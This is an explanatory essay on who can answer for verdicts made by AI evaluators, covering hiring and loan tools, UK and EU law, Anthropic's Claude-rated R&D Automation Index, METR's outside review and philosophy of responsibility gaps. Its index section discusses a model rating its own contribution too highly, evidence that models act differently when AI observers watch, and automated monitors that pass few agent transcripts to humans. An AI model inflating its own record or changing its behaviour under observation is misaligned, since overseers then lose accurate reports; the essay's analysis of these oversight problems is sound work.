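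A recruiter can open any candidate's entry in the tool and read the questions, answers and scores, but she can't change the ranking by editing a score. If she disagrees with the ranking, she has to work around it, while accepting it takes no effort. With hundreds of candidates, she may also have no time to read their answers.

The provider also sends some interviews to outside human assessors, who score each interview as a whole instead of answer by answer. The system records who or what produced each score, but the interface doesn't show this to the recruiter. She might compare a score from a model that saw one translated answer with a score from a person who saw the whole interview and could have been influenced by the candidate's spelling. Candidates don't know who or what scored them either, because they have been told only that AI will evaluate them.

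The researchers compared three ways to use the tool in high-volume recruitment, where candidates normally record a video interview.

| Use of the tool | What the recruiter still does | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Filter candidates at the start, then discard the scores | Assesses the videos of those who pass | May not look closely at borderline exclusions |
| Score candidates alongside the recruiter | Assesses the videos and sees the tool's scores | No rule says how to combine the two assessments |
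| Replace the videos and produce a shortlist | Chooses from the shortlist | Has little independent information with which to challenge the tool |

When a hiring tool's scores are used only to filter candidates, automation bias has a limited effect on those who pass, because later stages don't use the scores. But a recruiter may never see a candidate whom the tool excludes, so under the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment, her low score could well count as the decision.

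The researchers conclude that the process encourages automation bias as long as the recruiter repeats a check that the tool has already done. They recommend giving her different work. In this organisation, recruiters also match candidates to suitable vacancies, which the tool doesn't do. To decide whether someone would do better in elderly care or in a school kitchen, a recruiter has to read the answers, and she may notice a bad score along the way.

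This argument from the design of the process is plausible and fits the experiments in which people accepted wrong AI verdicts. But the assessment took place before the employer began using the tool, so it didn't measure what recruiters did. One of the researchers co-owns the firm the employer paid for the audit. In interviews three months later, staff said the employer had added formal checkpoints and new documentation to its hiring process, but the researchers don't report whether recruiters disagreed with the tool more often or more accurately.

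The proposal also has a drawback. If the recruiter matches candidates to jobs and nobody repeats the scoring, she can answer for the match but not for the score, so the employer would need someone else to test the scoring.

### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate personal characteristics such as reliability or financial position.

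The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI and data protection was written for the older law, but its criteria for reviewers suit the new test. The reviewer must take an active part rather than routinely apply the system's recommendation, and must have the authority and competence to go against it. She must weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors.

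This test comes closer to answerability than the CJEU's because it depends on what the person contributed. A loan officer who studies each file and agrees with the panel 98% of the time could pass it, although the panel's score might still count as a decision in the EU. An officer who spends forty seconds on each refusal would probably fail, no matter how often she reversed one.

Failing the UK test now has milder consequences. The 2025 Act allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, but sets tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The bank must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

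A UK bank could therefore stop asking officers to confirm every refusal and have them review only those that applicants contest. If the bank let officers spend the time saved on these reviews, they might have an hour for each file instead of forty seconds, along with the applicant's own account of what went wrong. But they would see only the cases of people who complained, and a baker who never learns that one evaluator gave her 81 may not realise that she has grounds to complain.

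## An AI company that has its own models rate its research

The baker can contest her refusal because the verdict was about her. When a company uses AI evaluators to measure its own work, nobody outside it receives a letter or has a file to check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, did this in September 2026 when it published its R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Claude models made the ratings. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

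If AI speeds up AI research, more capable systems could arrive sooner, leaving less time to test each one. Outsiders have little evidence of how much AI is speeding up the research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on patchy information that companies release voluntarily.

### From work records to a percentage

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index:

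1. It drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026.
2. It sorted the tasks into a tree of 542 headings, 378 of them at the finest level of detail.
3. A Claude model investigated how people carried out the tasks and how much they used AI.
4. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

The levels come from the research group Epoch AI and run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic found that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

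At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, just below the level that counts towards the headline figure. Two careful people could easily disagree about where close direction ends and supervision begins. If the rater had applied a slightly looser standard and moved a tenth of the AL3 work up to AL4, the headline figure would have risen from 26% to 32%. Moving a quarter of it would have raised the figure to 42%. Replacing the rater with a newer version could also change the figure, as happened with Sunkavalli's essay scores.

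Neither IT之家 nor Mint explains how the levels are converted into a percentage. Suppose the research consisted of 90 software repairs that take an hour each and 10 experiment designs that take 27 hours each, and Claude led only the repairs. Claude would lead 50% of the work if each category counted equally, 90% if each task counted equally, and 25% if each hour counted equally.

The date of the task list also affects comparisons over time. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) describes a chart that begins in August 2025, almost a year before the July records. If Anthropic applied the July list to earlier months, the index works like a price index with a fixed basket of goods. Using the same list throughout makes the months easier to compare but leaves out tasks that people had stopped doing by July.

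Mint's account of the method mentions no comparison with human raters. Anthropic's staff may not be the best people to provide one. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal Slack polls, some of them estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the company. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

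People outside Anthropic could read the records and rate the work without seeing Claude's answers. At half an hour per category, two people could each rate all 378 categories in a total of 378 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person. That seems like little work for such an important figure. Epoch AI has already rated more than sixty research tasks from 0 to 5, but it rated what current AI can automate in general, while Anthropic's ratings cover what happens inside one company.

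### A rater related to what it rates

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from another source. To demonstrate it, researchers have to hold quality constant, since a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. The label experiments in *The Silent Judge* and *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested how evaluators respond to a text's supposed source, so they don't establish self-preference.

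Unlike in those experiments, the rater for the index decides how much credit Claude should get for work it did with a person, rather than choosing between Claude's work and somebody else's. It relies partly on evidence that another Claude model collected. Suppose an engineer asks Claude to repair a training program and has to redirect it six times. If the model collecting the evidence reports only the opening request and the finished repair, the rater will probably rate the task AL4. Separating the rater from the model that collects the evidence doesn't help unless the rater can look at the original records itself.

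The rater could also count a faulty repair as complete if it has the same blind spots as the model that made the repair. A rater from another company would avoid direct self-preference, but it could still share errors with Claude, as the panel of nine models showed.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) suggests that models may also write differently for AI observers than for human ones. But on the paper's main measure, the change in vocabulary variety, the AI-observer condition did not differ significantly from any other.

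Anthropic has an interest in the result, though it isn't obvious whether a high or low figure would serve it better. A high figure could impress investors by suggesting that its models are productive, but it could also strengthen the case for expensive safety measures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

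### Who can answer for the 26%

Epoch AI developed the scale, so an outside body at least defined what the levels mean. Anthropic chose the tasks, the categories, the models that made the ratings, and AL4 as the headline level. If Anthropic had chosen AL3, the headline figure would have been "more than 90%". Someone at Anthropic should be able to explain each of these choices, even if that person rated none of the tasks.

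The records behind individual ratings include internal messages about unreleased models, which Anthropic is unlikely to publish. Its employees could check a rating against those records, but readers of the published figure can't.

The same announcement shows that even people inside the company may read little of such material. In August, about 30,000 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) were doing research and engineering at any one time. An automated monitor checked their actions beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent people about 50 of the highest-priority cases, or one flagged transcript in 2,000. For the rest, a person can be responsible only for how the system works, as with the bank's unanimous verdicts.

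Anthropic published the index in a blog post, so the company is responsible for it. It put a later finding about the pace of its research in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this point about another statement in the prospectus. In Bovens's terms, investors and regulators are a forum that can impose consequences. The blog post's readers can criticise the company but can't require it to disclose the ratings.

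Anthropic presents the index as information for the public, governments and outside researchers. The company's safety policy depends instead on how fast its models improve.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace of research

The policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity in its own AI development (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Underestimating the speedup could therefore delay these protections.

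The index isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Suppose a project used to need 100 hours of staff time, and Claude now leads 26 of those hours' worth of work, collaborates on 64 and has no effect on 10. Suppose also that the work Claude leads takes no staff time. If collaboration saves nothing, the project still takes 74 hours, and research goes 100 ÷ 74 = 1.35 times as fast. If collaboration halves the time, the project takes 42 hours, and research goes 2.4 times as fast. The same index reading is therefore consistent with a pace well below or well above the threshold. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for computers to finish experiments, even the larger saving might speed up research very little.

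Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 five days after publishing the index. Its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That estimate is compatible with a doubling but does not establish a sustained one. The card for Haiku 5.5 estimated 1.7 times. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

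METR based its estimate on test results instead of Claude's ratings of its own contribution. Anthropic combines its models' scores on many benchmarks into one capability score, and METR compared how fast that score rose before and after October 2025. But the benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

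The rise could also be faster for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with a lot of uncertainty. On the simplest reading, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, or a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold could depend on whether the whole acceleration counts or only the part due to AI.

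Anthropic concluded in its August risk report that its models were below the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already met the threshold. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it said in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

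Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The second depends partly on a forecast, so whoever answers for it has to defend assumptions about models that don't exist yet, and ratings of July's tasks can't justify those assumptions.

### What outside checkers can reach

METR's assessment is the most thorough outside check so far. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and wrote a report of around 100 pages. They saw test scores for unreleased models, staff surveys and internal documents on autonomous research. The summary of this material that thezvi quotes doesn't list the ratings behind the index, so METR may have checked the pace of research without checking the 26% figure.

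Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

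METR's researchers can answer to Anthropic for their conclusions because they have read the evidence, but they can't show the public most of it. Readers have to trust METR's competence and independence. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

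Anthropic has also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of employees. OpenAI pledged in September to match the commitment. Raj writes in *AI is now building AI* that the evaluators' tasks are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. McCandlish said that METR's assessment was separate from this arrangement and illustrated why the arrangement is a good idea.

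Employee-level access should let an embedded evaluator open an individual rating and compare it with the Slack messages behind it. But someone whose task is to monitor a metric might only receive the new percentage each month. The agreement would need to give evaluators the right to choose their own sample of ratings, have people redo them, and publish how often the human ratings differ from the model's. Anthropic could allow this without revealing what any of the tasks were. Allowing it would also help with decisions that outsiders can't currently verify. For example, at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that training of the next model would be delayed by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that the company's own documents are the only evidence for both the original date and the new one.

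In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. What the auditors have to test will determine whether they check the individual ratings. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own safety procedures might never look at the index. One who checks the published percentage against the company's table of ratings could find an arithmetic error but would not detect that a rater had rated Claude too highly. To detect that, the auditor would have to rate some of the tasks again from the work records.

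## Whether a person can take responsibility for a judgment they did not make

An auditor who re-rates some of Anthropic's tasks can defend her own ratings, but nobody at the company made the original ones. Likewise, the loan officer didn't make the panel's judgment about the baker. Philosophers have argued since Matthias's 2004 article about whether anyone can be responsible in such cases. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts the participants into those who doubt that technology creates responsibility gaps, those who accept the gaps without much worry, and those who consider them a serious problem.

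Much of this debate concerns harm done by autonomous weapons and cars. Someone injured in a crash mainly wants to know who was at fault and who will pay. The baker also wants to know why the bank refused her, and some of the arguments work less well for her question.

### Why nobody might be responsible

Applied to the bank, Matthias's argument runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she could foresee it and had enough control over it.
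2. Nobody could foresee that the lending policy evaluator would give the baker 48, and nobody controlled how it arrived at that number.
3. The evaluator can't be responsible either.
4. So no one is responsible for the 48.

As Danaher recounts in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Matthias thought society must either give up the benefits of machines that learn while in use or accept that they will do things for which nobody is responsible. A language model usually stays the same between versions, but the same problem can still arise because even its makers can't work out from a prompt what score it will give.

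The argument depends on what a person has to foresee to be responsible. The bank couldn't know that the baker's application would go wrong, but it could measure how often its panel is wrong. If it never measured this, it was negligent, and if it found an error rate of 5% and kept using the panel, it chose to expose applicants to that risk. Someone can be responsible for that choice, but the error rate is not a reason for refusing this particular loan.

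Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distinguish four gaps, which at the bank would be the following:

- **Culpability:** nobody is to blame for a wrong refusal.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain the refusal to the baker.
- **Public accountability:** nobody can explain the system to a regulator or the public.
- **Active responsibility:** nobody takes on the task of preventing wrong refusals.

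A measured error rate mostly closes the culpability gap and helps with public accountability. It does nothing to close the gap in moral accountability, which matters most to the baker. Khomkhunsorn (2025) makes a similar distinction in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denying that AI creates a culpability gap but accepting gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

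### Whether there is a gap at all

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology creates one. Danaher summarises his reasoning roughly like this:

1. Either responsibility for what a machine did traces back to a person, or it doesn't.
2. If it does, that person is responsible and there is no gap.
3. If it doesn't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then nobody is. The demand that someone be responsible was a mistake, so again there is no gap.

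The third step is convincing for some kinds of harm. If lightning burns down the bakery, the baker would be wrong to look for someone to blame. But the bank chose to judge her application, and it could have made sure someone could explain the result. If nobody can, her demand for reasons is still legitimate, and the bank has failed to meet it. The second step has a different weakness, because tracing the refusal to the officer's click identifies a person who may still be unable to explain it to her.

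A more practical reply is that people in charge of institutions have long answered for work they didn't do. A minister, for example, defends letters that officials drafted. Nyholm, whose view Danaher also reports, argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, just as they can for other people. Others compare the machine and its supervisor to a trained animal and its owner.

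The animal comparison shows the limit of this reply. If a dog bites someone, its owner can pay for the injury and buy a muzzle without knowing why the dog did it, and nobody expects her to defend its reasons. A manager who passes on a junior analyst's assessment is in a better position, because she can ask him why he scored the lending policy section so low and press him if his answer seems weak. An evaluator will also produce an answer, but that answer may have little to do with what produced the score. People misreport their reasons too, but the analyst can at least be persuaded that he was wrong and stand by a new view. So the bank can compensate applicants and prevent errors as it would with human staff, but someone has to check the score against the baker's file before the bank can give her reasons.

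Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people. For the baker's refusal, these might include the model's developers, whoever wrote the criteria, the analyst who chose the pass mark, and the officer. Luke Walton doesn't dispute this in *The Decision No One Authored*, but replies that many people can be connected to a decision that none of them thought through, because each accepted it ready-made from somebody else.

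Evidence about public opinion doesn't settle this disagreement. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites Noh's finding that laypeople spread responsibility across networks of people and AI systems. This suggests whom the public might blame, but not which of those people could explain why the baker was refused. A chapter in a Cambridge volume, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also argues that autonomous AI causes no responsibility gap, so scepticism about the gap is not a fringe view. But the sceptics' case gives stronger support to the claim that someone is responsible for using the system than to the claim that someone can justify each verdict.

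### Taking responsibility by saying so

Perhaps somebody could simply volunteer. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be unfair to blame him, but most people would be disturbed if he drove off as though the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener (2025), in a book that takes its central puzzle from a lorry driver, defends "strict moral answerability" and suggests that taking responsibility could be a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people owe each other by an act such as consenting or promising. Applied to AI evaluators, the argument would be:

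1. People can create permissions and obligations by declaring them. A patient permits an operation by consenting to it.
2. A person can owe others an answer for something that wasn't her fault.
3. So a person can make herself answerable for a verdict she neither made nor controlled.

The argument is about answerability and would be much weaker if it were about blame. Champagne and Tonkens proposed that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command. But blame requires a fault, so if the commander did nothing wrong, her declaration can't make her deserve blame, and if she did something wrong, she deserves blame with or without it.

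Suppose the loan officer adds "I take full responsibility for this decision" to the refusal letter. The baker now has somebody to write to. But if the officer never opened the file, she still can't give reasons for the refusal. To be answerable, she must be both obliged and able to answer, and her declaration creates only the obligation.

She may be able to make up the rest. If she has the file, the record of the verdict, time to review them and the power to reverse the refusal, she can find out whether it was right and then defend it or change it. Her declaration works like a promise to do this. Without those things she has promised something she can't deliver, and the bank can discipline her if the baker complains, which makes her a scapegoat even though she volunteered.

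She may also have had little choice, if her contract required her to sign that sentence. Walton argues that when nobody has thought a decision through, blame runs "downhill" to the employee who is nearest to it, easiest to replace and least able to refuse. The institution can then dismiss her, hire someone else for the same role and keep the same criteria. This account of the institution's incentives is plausible, but the preprint offers no data on who gets blamed.

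The same declaration means more from the head of lending, who can change the criteria and give officers more time. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions a related proposal by Goetze that people bear vicarious responsibility for outcomes they are morally entangled with. This seems to fit the managers who chose the panel better than the officer who happened to receive the file. But before the head of lending could say why the bank refused the baker, she would have to read the baker's file or rely on someone who had.

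### Gaps that may be worth accepting

Philosophers who disagree about whether responsibility gaps exist mostly agree that a gap would be bad. Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome:

1. Some moral choices are tragic. Two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and whatever a person does leaves a moral stain.
2. People cope by convincing themselves that there was no conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and living with the consequences. Each of these has a cost.
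3. Passing the choice to a machine can cost less, because no other person has to carry it.
4. That benefit comes only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

One of Danaher's examples is a physician who has time and resources to save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50. He doesn't claim that delegating to machines is always right, and he warns that some designs make tragic choices more harmful.

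The argument is strongest when there is no reason to prefer either option. If the two patients' claims really are equal, the physician couldn't explain why she chose one over the other, so the families lose little if a machine chooses. But a coin toss would work just as well, and it would be clear that the choice was arbitrary. If an evaluator scores one patient 71 and the other 69, there appears to be a reason for the choice when there isn't one. Someone must also have decided that the claims were equal and that a machine could break the tie, and that person can be asked to justify both decisions.

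Loan refusals are rarely tragic in this sense. The baker's cash flow and credit history supported different decisions, and the bank's policy didn't settle which to make, but the bank could have resolved the conflict by deciding how much weight to give each. Treating her case as a tragic choice would excuse the bank from finishing its lending policy.

Danaher also notes that some philosophers think blame and punishment are often cruel and unjust. If they are right, it may be no loss that nobody can be punished for a wrong refusal. The baker would still want an explanation and a correction, neither of which requires punishing anyone.

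### Meaningful human control

Most people in this debate would rather prevent gaps than live with them. Their best-developed proposal is meaningful human control, which began as a demand that people, not algorithms, control decisions to use force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out two requirements for it in 2018, which Walton summarises:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. Its behaviour changes when those reasons change.
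- **Tracing:** its behaviour traces back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who has an appropriate moral understanding of what it does.

Suppose the bank adds to its criteria that payments missed during a flood shouldn't count against an applicant. If the credit history evaluator keeps marking applicants down for those payments, tracking has failed. Tracing fails if nobody involved understands which conclusions the panel's scores can and can't support.

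Giving a person a "Confirm" button is not enough to meet these requirements. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, turn the idea into properties that developers can aim for. One is that a person's responsibility should be proportional to her ability and authority to control the system. An officer with forty seconds per file would then carry only a small share of the responsibility.

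But tracing requires only one person to understand the system, and that person could be an engineer. The bank could meet both requirements even if the officer who signs the letter understood almost nothing about the panel. The proposal was designed to keep a system connected to someone, and the baker needs to reach that person.

### The authorship objection

Walton argues that even a person with full control can fail to judge the question. His example is a firm that trains a system on its old hiring records to predict "high performers". A recruiter sees the ranking and can always overrule it. The system follows the firm's stated reasons, and people at the firm understand how it works, so it appears to meet both requirements. Yet no one decided what a good performer in this job is. The recruiter inherited a definition that came from the data and the vendor's choice of what to predict.

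The argument can be put this way:

1. Responsibility for a judgment requires that someone has actually judged the terms on which it turns, such as what the system should look for and how good an output must be.
2. Tracking and tracing take those terms as given and ask whether people control the system within them.
3. So people can have meaningful control of a decision without anybody being properly responsible for its terms.

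A defender can reply that tracking requires responding to the *relevant moral* reasons. If the firm's old records favoured men, a system that copies them isn't tracking those reasons, so it already fails the standard of meaningful human control. Walton answers that control and authorship can each exist without the other. A system that sorts customer-support requests by urgency might use a definition of urgency that everyone accepts, and so track the right reasons, while the operator follows its ranking without judging whether she should. Conversely, a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has made a bad judgment herself.

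The commander example is persuasive because it shows that being the author of a decision doesn't make it right. The support example is less persuasive, because if the definition of urgency is correct and the operator could defend it when asked, it isn't obvious what is missing. Walton answers that being ready to defend a standard is different from having judged it, and that somebody must have judged it at some point.

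That person doesn't have to be the one who signs. Walton describes a physician who uses AI to draft notes about her patients. Her profession set the standards for clinical records, and she adopted them when she joined it. She checks each draft against what happened at the appointment and decides whether to sign it. By contrast, the recruiter's firm bought a product with a standard built in, and buying it was not a decision to adopt that standard for this job.

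### Whether visible weights are enough

A record that shows the officer the criteria and weights seems to answer the objection, because it lets the officer see the inherited terms. How fully it answers the objection depends on what lies behind those terms. Suppose three banks show their officers the same screen, on which each of the baker's four scores counts for a quarter of the total.

At the first bank, the record also includes the head of lending's reason for choosing equal weights, which is that a small firm's cash flow can change quickly. The officer can't change the weights, but she considers whether this reason applies to a bakery, decides that it does, and refuses the loan. She can answer for the refusal much as the physician answers for her notes.

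At the second bank, the weights are equal because nobody changed the software's default. The officer can tell the baker what the weights are but can't justify them, because nobody decided what they should be. An auditor can use the record to discover that nobody made this judgment, but that doesn't help the baker.

The third bank lets officers adjust the weights with a slider. An officer who never moves it inherits the default weights, just as an officer without a slider does. An officer who moves it freely might approve one bakery and refuse another with the same figures, and an applicant could fairly object that her loan depended on who opened her file.

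Someone with authority must have chosen the weights for a reason, and the officer must be able to judge whether that reason fits the case in front of her. When it doesn't, she must be able to act, such as by setting the verdict aside or sending the file to whoever chose the weights, but she doesn't need permission to change the weights whenever she disagrees with them. If she can't act, seeing the weights could leave her worse off, because she would knowingly sign refusals she thought were unjustified.

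Walton's demand that someone has already made the judgment may be too strict for verdicts that people contest. Suppose the officer at the second bank gets a letter from the baker and only then considers whether equal weights make sense. She concludes that they don't, persuades the head of lending to change them, and reopens the case. Somebody has now judged the weights, though only after the refusal, and the baker has lost only time. The demand matters most for verdicts that nobody contests, because no letter prompts anyone to think about those cases.

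### Two other accounts of what a person needs

Other writers have described what a person needs to challenge or defend a judgment. In *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp propose giving "defeaters" to users who have no independent way to verify a system's output. An undercutting defeater is information that the system is unreliable in this case, for instance that the bank tested its cash flow evaluator only on shops. A rebutting defeater is independent information that the output is wrong, such as a bank statement showing that the baker made a payment recorded as missed.

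Their 2025 account of operator contestability builds on this idea by requiring that the person who oversees a system have access to the relevant reasons and the authority and capacity to act on them. Jing instead sets out conditions for a community to rely on an interpretation, such as a historian's account of why something happened. Readers must be able to tell whose judgment it is, that person or group must be able to state the reasons for it, and counterexamples must be able to change the interpretation. In an institution, Jing adds, someone must also be able to downgrade or withdraw the conclusion, and a person or an explicit structure must bear the consequences.

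| Condition | Operator contestability | Jing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Access to the relevant reasons | Someone can state the reasons |
| Competence | Capacity to act on them | Not listed separately |
| Power and time | Authority to act on them | Counterexamples can change the judgment, and someone can withdraw it |
| Someone to answer to | Not listed | Readers know whose judgment it is, and someone bears the consequences |

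Contestability concerns the officer's relation to the panel. An officer could have everything contestability requires, and reverse many verdicts, without owing the baker an explanation. Jing's account is about answering the readers who will question a judgment, but it was written for scholarship, where a careful reply can take months. It doesn't specify how much a person must know or how much time she needs.

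Each account also improves on the four conditions in one way. A rebutting defeater usually comes from outside the panel's record. If an evaluator's summary left out the baker's largest order, the officer could study every score, weight and dissent without learning that the order existed. She therefore needs access to the grounds of a verdict and also some way to find evidence the panel never considered. Jing adds that the power to change a verdict has to last. An officer who can reverse a refusal only until the letters go out at five o'clock can do nothing with an objection that arrives the following week.

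### When only the organisation can answer

Perhaps no single employee can meet these conditions. One person at the bank understands credit data, another wrote the lending policy, and a third knows how the evaluators fail. If the baker asks why she was refused, each can give part of the answer.

List and Pettit argue in their 2011 book *Group Agency* that an organisation can be responsible in its own right. To be responsible, it must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and weigh its options, and control which one it takes. Part of their case comes from the discursive dilemma, which shows that a group's view isn't simply the sum of its members' views.

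The same dilemma makes it hard to find an individual who is responsible for a group's decision. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a result by Braham and van Hees about such decisions. If a procedure leaves no responsibility gap and doesn't fragment responsibility (roughly, make different people responsible for different parts of the outcome), one person must determine the decision alone. The bank could come close to this by letting its officer overrule the whole panel. She would then be the obvious person to hold responsible, but as the recruiter's case shows, she could have the final say without having judged the question.

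The bank meets List and Pettit's conditions for many of its choices. It can decide what error rate to accept, defend its weights to a regulator and change them when the defence fails. It can also answer for a particular refusal if the three employees go through the baker's file together and write her a letter that none of them could have written alone, giving reasons they are prepared to revise.

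A letter that the compliance department assembles from the evaluators' logs might contain the same sentences, but nobody has considered whether they justify the refusal, and there may be no one whom a good objection would persuade. An organisation can answer for a decision when no single member can, provided that its members can do so together. The bank's employees can't do that if none of them knows anything about the case.

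Danaher notes that List has extended the idea to machines, suggesting that some AI systems could bear a form of moral and legal responsibility, as group agents do. This might settle who pays for a harm, but the bank would still have to explain why it acted on the system's verdict, since doing so was its own decision.

If only the bank answers for the decision, it can apologise and pay compensation, but it can't feel ashamed of having treated the baker carelessly, whereas the officer who skipped her file might. The officer also has less reason to read the next file if the bank answers for every complaint. Shareholders bear the cost of any fine, though they probably never saw the criteria.

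The bank can keep some of this by attaching names to the parts of its answer. It could reply to the baker in its own name and still list who chose the weights, who checked the credit history and who decided to refuse. Each person would have to defend only her own judgments, and any part of the decision without a name would be one the bank had left to its software.
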